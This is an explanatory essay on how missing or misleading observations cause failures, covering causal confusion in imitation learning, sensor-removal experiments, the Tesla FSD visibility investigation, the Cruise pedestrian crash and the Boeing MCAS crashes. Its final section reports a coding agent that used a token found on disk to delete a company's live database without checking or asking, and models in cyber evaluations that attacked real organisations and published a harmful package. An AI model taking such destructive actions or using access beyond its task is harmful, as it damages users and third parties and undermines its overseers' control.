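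Yu and colleagues say they designed these tasks to expose the blind spots of color cameras. Kim and colleagues also knew in advance that temperature and the contents of the bottle were the missing variables, and they had sensors that could detect them. Such experiments show how much harm a known missing variable can do, but not how often robots in ordinary use lack an important one, or whether anyone would notice. No one can list every variable that a car driving on cameras alone lacks. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that filters of this kind may miss new hazards and confidently rate unfamiliar, risky situations as safe.

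The value of a sensor also varies greatly from task to task. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials with one robot arm for *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. The robot placed a rigid block successfully in 15 of 25 trials both with and without touch sensing. When it had to retrieve a marker from an opaque bag without a wrist camera, adding touch raised its successes from 13 to 49 out of 60. Adding a wrist camera instead of touch raised them to 30, so a different sensor recovered part of the loss. The researchers trained each policy only once, so chance differences in training may account for some of these gaps.

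*Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that removing force sensing cut a robot's average success by 11 percent. Without this sensing, the robot was more likely to miss the apple it was supposed to peel and make the peeling motions in empty air.

Supplying the missing information does not always fix the problem. *MuseVLA* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot hand on tasks that required a thermal camera, radar or a microphone, such as finding a ringing phone under a towel. With color images alone, the robot chose the right object in 42 percent of trials and completed the task in 22 percent. With the raw images from all the sensors added, it chose the right object in 92 percent but completed the task in only 33 percent, because it handled the objects less well. Completion rose to 76 percent when the robot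 selected one relevant sensor and overlaid its reading on the objects in question.

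## Experiments in which fewer observations improved performance

Most of the robots in the previous experiments did worse without a sensor, but in several experiments, agents performed better after researchers removed some of their inputs. In theory, removing an observation can never help, because the agent could ignore it. But agents learn from limited data and can learn to rely on the wrong observation.

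### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two neural networks that learn to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from recorded images. The first network's images show the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded braking well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly. Without the light, the second has to learn to brake for pedestrians, so it drives better.

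Suppose the recordings have 10 images per second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. If the first network predicts braking exactly when the light is on, it is wrong only on the first image of each braking period and the first image after it. That is 2 errors in 600 images, or 99.7 percent accuracy, and more recordings of the same driver would give the same score. When the network drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

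De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though "causal confusion" is now the usual name. The network treats an effect of the driver's action as the cause of that action. This does no harm while the driver is in control, but the network fails once its own actions determine whether the light is on.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments in five simulated environments: a car on a hill, a hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, some agents also observed the previous action, shown for example as a small digit on the game screen. These agents needed many more demonstrations to match the agents without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the agent that saw the digit predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played.

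They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. An agent that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other agent. The results varied widely between runs.

Their repair was to find out by experiment which variables matter:

1. Train one network that can act on any subset of the variables, by masking a random subset in each training example. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion subsets.
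2. Let the network act using one subset, and record the total reward.
3. Estimate from these totals how much each variable helps or hurts, choose a more promising subset, and repeat.

On the hill and the hopping robot, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes and identified the correct variables. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched an agent that had never seen the digit. Asking the expert what to do in states where the subsets disagreed, an alternative method, worked on the first two tasks but not on the Atari games.

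This procedure could discard a variable that indicates a rare hazard, because the hazard would probably not occur in a few dozen trial episodes. Walsh and colleagues' method of choosing variables from sample tasks could also discard such a variable.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Later researchers found the same problem in more realistic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion and proposes a remedy that needs only recordings. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that causal confusion also affects reward functions learned from people's preferences, even when the number of preferences is large.

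In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that physical robots can perform better without observing the position of their own arm, which they usually receive along with camera images. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to put a pen in a holder from 300 demonstrations, all at a table 80 cm high. The results table shows successes out of 30 trials.

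| What the robot received | 80 cm, as in training | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and arm position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the position adjusted by hand for table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, with random noise added to the arm's height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Cameras only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Cameras only, including two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

At the training height, all five versions look equally good. Correcting only the arm position input restored every success, so that input caused the failures (second row). The robot had apparently memorized which movement to make at each arm position.

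Removing the overhead camera also helped. With the table at 100 cm, the robot's success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. But with only the overhead camera, the success rate at new table heights was 22 percent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing inputs works only if the remaining cameras show everything relevant to the task.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small network to correct a larger one that controls a robot. When a person takes over the robot, the small network learns the difference between the person's action and the action the large network proposed. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large network alone succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials, and adding the small network's corrections raised this to 95 percent. When the small network also received the proposed action as an input,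 success fell to 40 percent, lower than with no corrections.

Giving the network the proposed action as an input changes what it has to learn. The correction equals the person's action minus the proposed action, so a network that receives the proposed action can cancel it exactly, and must then learn the person's whole action from the images. The paper proves that these two learning problems are equivalent, but not that the result must be bad. Copying the person's whole action could work with enough data, but a small network with only a few takeovers to learn from can't do it.

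Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) revised the claim that a longer history hurts performance in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They compared how closely each action depended on the previous one in human demonstrations and in trained robots. Older policies, which output a single best guess, depended on past actions more than people did. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, depended on them too little. Diffusion policies still got worse with a longer history, but training them to reconstruct their past actions made the history useful.

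Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that even plain training often works with a long history. In a simple lifting task, a longer history didn't hurt performance, whatever the amount of data. In two harder tasks, it hurt performance when data was scarce, but less so as they added demonstrations. One common network design failed in many cases where another succeeded. They add that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far causal confusion explains failures in diffusion policies.

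An extra input that hurts one agent may help another that has more data or a better design, so poor results with the input don't show that the information is useless.

### Two rules for deciding what to discard

In these experiments, people chose which inputs to remove. Other methods learn what to discard, usually by one of two rules.

The first rule keeps whatever helps to predict reward. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a world model whose latent state must predict the reward and the next latent state. A second network also predicts the next latent state, but from the full history. If its predictions are better, the latent state has lost useful information, and training adjusts it. This rule approximates the strictest of the criteria for merging states that Walsh and colleagues list. It doesn't penalize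 keeping irrelevant details, so Freed and colleagues also limit how much information the latent state can hold.

The method averaged 701 points on six simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, changing colors and a moving camera. DreamerV3, a leading method that learns by reconstructing images, averaged 277. Replacing only the new training objective with image reconstruction lowered the method's average to 417. But on two robot-arm tasks with fixed backgrounds, its results did not differ significantly from DreamerV3's, although it used less than a third as many learned parameters.

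The second rule is to keep whatever the agent's actions control. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits a latent state of 192 numbers into 128 for things the agent controls and 64 for everything else. Training requires that a network can predict the agent's action from two successive values of the 128 numbers, and it penalizes the other 64 if they reveal the action. The agent then plans with only the 128.

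They compared this with two similar world models that don't split the latent state, one from *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026). The table gives success rates for a simulated arm reaching a target pose.

| | No distractions | Two moving rectangles at the edge of the image |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM, which only predicts the next latent state | 86% | 7% |
| Sensorimotor World Model, which also infers actions | 66% | 10% |
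| CF-JEPA, which plans only with what it controls | 61% | 48% |

Discarding what the agent doesn't control made it far more robust to the rectangles, but CF-JEPA had the lowest score without them.

### How each rule can lose a rare hazard

The reward rule, applied exactly, keeps any variable that ever changes the reward. But a limited latent state has to leave something out, and the training objective determines what it leaves out first. Freed and colleagues prove that, with good enough predictors, the gap between their objective and its maximum equals the amount of relevant information the latent state has lost.

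Suppose a camera can now detect the hazard, which is present in one of every 10,000 decisions. Leaving out this observation loses at most 0.0015 bits of information about the reward per decision. Leaving out a variable that is true half the time and changes the reward slightly can lose a full bit, nearly 700 times as much. Two equally rare hazards carry the same amount of information, even if one reduces the reward by 1,000 and the other by 2.

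A method that minimizes squared error in the predicted reward would instead strongly favor keeping the hazard variable, provided that the hazard occurs in training. Leaving out a hazard that lowers the reward by 1,000 would add about 100 to the average squared error, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split variable that changes the reward by 1. In a simulator without ambulances, the hazard variable never changes the reward, so either version can drop it without penalty.

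More data doesn't help if the reward leaves out the harm. An agent rewarded for making progress and avoiding collisions may lose nothing by blocking an ambulance. In that case, discarding observations of ambulances would be correct by the standard of the rule that selects observations, even with unlimited data and ambulances on every street.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable the agent needs to choose a safe action. They conclude that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. Their support for this is mainly logical, since the studies they discuss measured task performance and not missed hazards. Their definition of a world model includes a separate prediction of safety cost, so training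 would encourage the model to keep information about the ambulance, provided someone had included blocked ambulances in that cost.

The control rule can discard information about an approaching ambulance, even if ambulances are common in training and blocking one is heavily penalized, because the car's steering and braking don't determine whether one is approaching. Braking does shift the ambulance's position in the rear camera image, so the latent state might keep some information about it. But parked cars and lane markings reveal the car's motion just as well, and the rule doesn't favor keeping the flashing lights that distinguish an ambulance from a van.

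In Byrd and colleagues' design, the ambulance would probably end up among the 64 numbers that the planner ignores. The planner scores a plan only by how close the controlled part comes to its goal, so a plan that blocks the ambulance could score the same as one that makes way for it. Byrd and colleagues assume that uncontrolled things never affect the controlled part, and they acknowledge that a person working next to a robot would violate this assumption.

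Freed and colleagues may have seen a milder version of this failure. In one of their tasks, an arm has to reach a randomly placed target. Their method scored 930, and no competing method exceeded 598. They suggest that many of the competing methods represent the target poorly because they focus on what the agent's actions influence, and the arm can't move the target.

The control rule can also lose information about things the agent does control. *Sensorimotor World Models* cites an example in which a method that infers one action at a time fails to distinguish two controllable states. Known proofs that such methods recover the right state require, among other things, a finite number of states and no randomness in the controlled part. The paper does not claim that those guarantees apply to its own method.

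### When a smaller set of observations is safer

Removing an input makes an agent safer if the input misleads it in situations it will meet, and if the remaining inputs still show everything that could change the right action. Zhao and colleagues' overhead camera met both conditions when their robot was moving a pen. It might not meet the second if the robot shared its table with people, because a hand reaching in could be visible only from above. Their trials measured whether the robot completed its task, so they could not have revealed this danger.

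A test can favor the wrong choice. Suppose removing a car's rear camera cuts ordinary driving errors from 2 percent of trips to 1 percent. On 1 trip in 10,000, an ambulance approaches from behind. The car makes way nine times in ten with the camera and never without it.

| | With rear camera | Without rear camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors in 1,000 test trips | about 20 | about 10 |
| Chance that the test includes no ambulance | 90% | 90% |
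| Ordinary errors in a million trips | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Ambulances blocked in a million trips | 10 | 100 |

The test will probably show that removing the camera halves the errors with no drawback. In service, the change prevents 10,000 ordinary errors but causes 90 more ambulances to be blocked. The change is an improvement only if blocking an ambulance is less than about 111 times as bad as an ordinary error. The same question applies to real sensors in Tesla's argument for driving with cameras alone.

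Giving rare cases more weight in the score helps only if the test includes rare cases. In the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, the color camera's accuracy in predicting the safety label drops from 87 to 63 percent when safe and unsafe images have equal total weight, while infrared scores 98 percent on the same measure. Calculating either balanced figure requires some unsafe images in the test.

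Designers can often correct the misleading habit without removing the sensor. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, adding noise to the arm's height recovered many of the lost successes. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system whose developers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, which forced the system to use other cues.

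The normal policy and the safety check can also use different inputs. In the wax experiment, only the filter needed the infrared camera. A driving agent could likewise ignore the rear camera when steering, while a separate monitor checks that camera for ambulances.

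## Accident investigations of vehicles and aircraft

Tesla's driver-assistance system used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves and loses much less performance than a camera in glare, fog or dust. Thubron reports in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* that Tesla removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Tesla then started removing the short-range ultrasonic sensors too, leaving only cameras.

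NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, has been investigating since 2024 what happens when those cameras have poor visibility. Other investigators have examined a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. The investigators had to reconstruct what each system had observed because these events were not planned experiments.

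### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla dropped radar, it added software that NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 based on four crash reports. One described a November 2023 crash in Rimrock, Arizona, in which a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024). On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened that analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal and another causing an injury. It also lists six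 more recent incidents for analysis.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. At 60 mph a car covers 88 feet per second, so a warning that late is of little use. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

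Glare is easier to handle than the unseen ambulance. A washed-out image usually looks different from a clear one, so a monitor using the same camera can in principle detect that the view is poor, though not what the glare is hiding. The indistinguishability argument rules this out only where a degraded image looks like a clear image of an empty road.

Tesla started developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have prevented the crash only if the driver had reacted in time. When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

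The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labeling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Poor labels can also weaken the monitor, since engineers need labeled examples of fog, glare and dust to train and test it.

On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12. Several of those in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern the limits of the cameras and the monitor:

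- which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognize at all;
- how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- how long it takes to recognize an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage;
- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust its training and test data contain;
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
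- what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more missed detections.

Tesla can answer the first of these questions only for conditions that someone has thought to test. The last question is about the trade-off between needless stops and missed hazards.

NHTSA also asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) guesses from the title that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss.

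The investigation appeared to still be open in early December 2026. The most recent account, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), treats it as ongoing, but the publisher labels the article as AI-generated from public information.

### When the camera and the radar disagree

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025, in a post that Electrek (2025) reproduced. He said this "sensor contention" is why Waymo's driverless taxis can't use highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

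The argument is still worth taking seriously, because a sensor with many false alarms can do harm. Suppose the camera shows a clear road and the radar reports an obstacle. In this invented example, the camera misses a stopped vehicle once in 100,000 moments in good light and once in 1,000 in strong glare. A poor radar and a good one both detect 90 percent of the vehicles the camera misses, but the poor one mistakes a bridge or a sign for an obstacle once in 1,000 moments, and the good one once in a million. The table shows how likely the obstacle is to be real in each case.

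| | Poor radar | Good radar |
|---|---|---|
| Good light | 0.9% | 90% |
| Strong glare | 47% | 99.9% |

If a car with the poor radar braked at every disagreement between radar and cameras in good light, it would brake needlessly more than 100 times for each real obstacle. A designer might reasonably ignore that radar in good light, but in glare its warning is right almost half the time. The car therefore has to weigh the sensors by how reliable each one is under the current conditions. To do that, it must detect when glare is impairing its cameras, which Tesla's monitor failed to do, according to NHTSA.

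Musk has conceded part of this. He wrote to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar now added more noise than signal. Electrek replies that high-resolution imaging radar has been widely available for years, and reports that Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of removing radar. Tesla has claimed that its camera-only Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their active-safety ratings, but those ratings come from staged tests, which reveal little about performance in fog or glare.

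Waymo takes the opposite approach and combines cameras, radar and lidar. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying that more sensors improve performance but add complexity. He considers cameras alone "a very reasonable way to go" for an assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. He says weak sensing makes safety stop improving too early for a driverless car that is meant to be far safer than people. FSD is currently an assistance product, so his concession covers the system that NHTSA is investigating.

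Waymo (2026) states that more than 200 million miles of driving have settled the question in favor of using several sensors. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes one piece of evidence, that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than when Waymo left any out. The comparison did not measure crashes, though better visibility should reduce them, and Waymo has as much at stake as Tesla. More sensor input also does not always improve performance, since the robot hand that received more sensor images in the MuseVLA experiments handled objects less well.

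NHTSA doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the defect it alleges is that the monitor fails to detect a degraded view and warn the driver. Tesla could in principle fix that without radar by warning drivers sooner and more often, though this would interrupt them more.

### Cruise: a pedestrian the car stopped tracking

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco seconds after another car had hit her. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the investigation included a separate engineering report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

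| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk beyond the intersection. The Cruise car, accelerating at 5.5 mph, soon predicts that she will cross its lane. |
| −4.8 | She is in the next lane, in the path of a Nissan. The car's own predictions are consistent with a collision between them, but it does not consider one. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the car's camera. |
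| −2.0 | The car loses track of her. From here on it recognizes her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly. |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer because something occupies the space ahead. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath. |
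| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

The car had been tracking the pedestrian for 30 seconds before she stepped into the crosswalk. The engineers found no hardware or software failure, but the software that turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects lost track of her. Koopman comments that the car behaved as if it had forgotten her. An agent with a well-maintained belief state would not have forgotten her, because failing to see someone who was a few feet away two seconds ago is weak evidence that she has gone. The agent should instead shift most of its probability for her location to places its sensors can't see.

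At the moment of impact, the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. The collision software relied on the objects the car had been tracking just before, so it classified the impact as a side collision. Yet a wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them. She was therefore in the car's sensor data but missing from the information it used to choose its next move, much like the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

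Pulling over was meant as a precaution that would clear the lane after a side collision, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. Staying put would have blocked traffic but been acceptable in both cases, so the car could have acted safely without knowing which had happened. Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of earlier Cruise cars for stalling and blocking streets may have encouraged a design that moved out of the way quickly.

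Cruise had remote assistants who could have served as an oracle. They connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. A much cruder check for wheel slip finally stopped it. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the car slowed to a halt without identifying the cause. Without this check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

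In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision, and stated that with the update the car would have remained stationary. The engineers had also named the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor, but the recall description doesn't mention a remedy for that. NHTSA closed its case in January 2025 (*Automated Driving System*, 2025), after Cruise had ceased operations.

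Cruise paid for both reports, and the engineering one is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that they present the company as favorably as possible. The law firm stresses that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Koopman accepts this but replies that a driverless car has to respond sensibly to other people's accidents. He also objects that the engineering report keeps changing its standard of comparison, crediting the car with better predictions than a human driver's when the car accelerates toward a pedestrian, then excusing its failure to understand a collision in the next lane.

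### Boeing: a second sensor that the software ignored

The Boeing 737 MAX carried a second sensor that would have exposed the fault in both of its crashes. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand.

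A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack. MCAS used only one vane at a time, switching sides between flights. It could not distinguish a high reading caused by a near-stall, when the nose should come down, from one caused by a faulty vane, when pushing the nose down was dangerous.

Invented figures can illustrate why the faulty vane deserved attention. Suppose an airliner comes close to a stall in these conditions on one flight in a million, and each vane falsely reads high on one flight in 100,000. A high reading from a single vane is false ten times out of eleven. If faults in the two vanes are independent, both read falsely high on only one flight in 10 billion, so when both read high, a real problem is 10,000 times as likely as two faulty vanes.

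Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report that the left angle-of-attack vane read 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated the vane, and mechanics had installed it the day before the crash. The false reading caused MCAS, an automatic flight control function, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

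Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the left angle-of-attack vane read 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the right one read about 15. Investigators agree that MCAS, an automated flight control system, acted on a false reading, but they still disagree about what caused it. Ethiopia's final report attributes it to an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) considers a bird strike most likely.

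An earlier design of MCAS was harder to trigger by mistake. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, it required both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it raised that limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition, so the system checked one fewer variable before acting.

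Boeing accepted a single vane because it did not rate an unintended activation in normal flight as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other effects of a faulty vane, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had intended every aircraft to alert the crew when the vanes disagreed, but because of a software error the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

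The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground, with redesigned software:

- MCAS compares both vanes, and the software disables it for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. Boeing gives the threshold as 5.5 degrees with the flaps up.
- It acts once each time the angle becomes too high, where the old version could act again and again.
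- It can no longer move the stabilizer so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column.

The vanes' readings differed by 21 degrees in the first crash and by about 59 in the second, so the comparison would have disabled MCAS in both.

When two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, comparing them doesn't reveal which is wrong. Boeing avoided Musk's question about which sensor to trust by disabling MCAS whenever the vanes disagree, which works because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. A car can't stop monitoring the road when its camera and radar disagree, so it has to continue, slow down or hand over to a driver who may not be ready.

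A computer with three sensors can reject one that disagrees with the other two, but the two that agree may both be wrong. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same position as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down until the crew intervened. The invented figures above assume that sensors fail independently, but ice can affect several at once.

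### Crashes without a denominator

Investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second, but their findings don't show how often such failures occur. Nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas don't give a crash rate, because the number of cars doesn't show how much their owners used FSD. The nine crashes also can't show whether poor visibility makes FSD more dangerous, because NHTSA selected them for poor visibility. If 2 percent of FSD miles and 2 percent of FSD crashes occurred in glare, fog and dust, those conditions would add no risk. If 20 percent of the crashes occurred there, each mile in those conditions would be about 12 times as risky as a mile in clear conditions.

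NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't allow a comparison between visibility conditions. Similarly, NHTSA analyzed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision, but its summary doesn't give the number of pedestrians the cars passed without incident.

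Hindsight makes the missing variable look more obvious than it was. Investigators know what the harm was and work backward to the observation that would have prevented it. After the Cruise crash, the software plainly should have checked for a person under the car before moving. Beforehand, that was one of a great many hazards it might have checked for, including fallen power lines, leaking fuel and children behind the rear bumper. Cruise employees, who used the phrase "insane hypothetical", told the law firm's investigators that it was unrealistic to expect the car to track the pedestrian through such an impact.

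Documents written before an accident are a partial safeguard, because they show what the designers had already considered. Boeing had assessed the effects of an unintended MCAS activation, so the failure was a known unknown to the company. Boeing underestimated its consequences. "Radar Saves Us" might show something similar about Tesla, depending on what it contains and when Tesla's engineers wrote it.

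Investigators also rarely hear of occasions when the same hidden factor did no harm, but they did in the Lion Air case. On the evening before the crash, another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same vane reading 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric stabilizer trim and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not that they had switched off the trim, and the next crew took off without knowing this.

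## Incidents with software agents that lacked or ignored decisive information

The Lion Air crew that took off on October 29 could learn about the previous flight only from what its crew had written in the log. Software agents built on language models depend on written records even more, because nearly everything they observe reaches them as text.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue a text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as programs that open files or query a database. In each run, the text begins with instructions from the developer and the user. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next command based on the whole text. If the text grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit something that matters later.

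A software agent observes only the text it has accumulated, so a test database and a live one can look identical until the agent requests something that differs between them. A car can't add a rear camera when traffic behaves oddly, but a software agent can often open the documentation, run a read-only query, or ask the user. The indistinguishability argument covers only states that look the same whatever the agent does, and a single harmless query can distinguish many of the states a software agent encounters. But the agent has to make the query, and the text it already has may be false.

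### A coding agent deletes a live database

The AI Incident Database records that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses. PocketOS stored its data with the cloud provider Railway. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing.

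In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that one call to Railway's programming interface had deleted the database's storage volume and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old, so Crane's team began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

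Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on the disk and used it to call the company's API, which deleted the volume immediately. Someone who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

The agent could have looked this up. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help after losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee quotes the interface's documentation, "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data," and adds that the 48-hour recovery period described on another documentation page applies only to the website. An agent that opened only that page might have concluded that it could undo the deletion.

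Other details come only from Crane. He says his team had created the token to manage web domains, as gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) recounts, and did not know it could delete volumes. If so, the agent could not have learned everything the token could do by asking the team. But it could have asked whether to delete the volume, and they could have refused without knowing anything about the token.

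Crane asked the agent why it had acted, and Jacobs quotes its answer in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read the documentation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to treat such self-reported details with caution. A log of the agent's commands would show whether it had opened the documentation, but no log could confirm that it "guessed". That is an interpretation the model wrote after the event, in reply to an angry customer.

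A rough calculation supports reading the documentation before deleting. Suppose reading it takes one minute and a wrong deletion wastes 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes. If the documentation settles whether the deletion is safe, reading it saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong deletion exceeds 1 in 1,800. An agent would need very good evidence to put the chance below that for a volume it had never inspected.

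Railway has since extended its 48-hour recovery period to deletions made through the API. The change gives agents no new information, but users can now recover their data if an agent makes the same mistake.

### Tests that were less isolated than the models were told

The PocketOS agent apparently failed to look something up. In a group of tests that Anthropic reported the same year, the models' instructions contained a false statement, and the models already had the evidence against it.

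Anthropic regularly tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that models had broken into real organizations' systems during such exercises. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. A wider search of the records later found a fourth incident.

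- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into a real company's system after its intended target had shut down. It stopped when it recognized the company's name.
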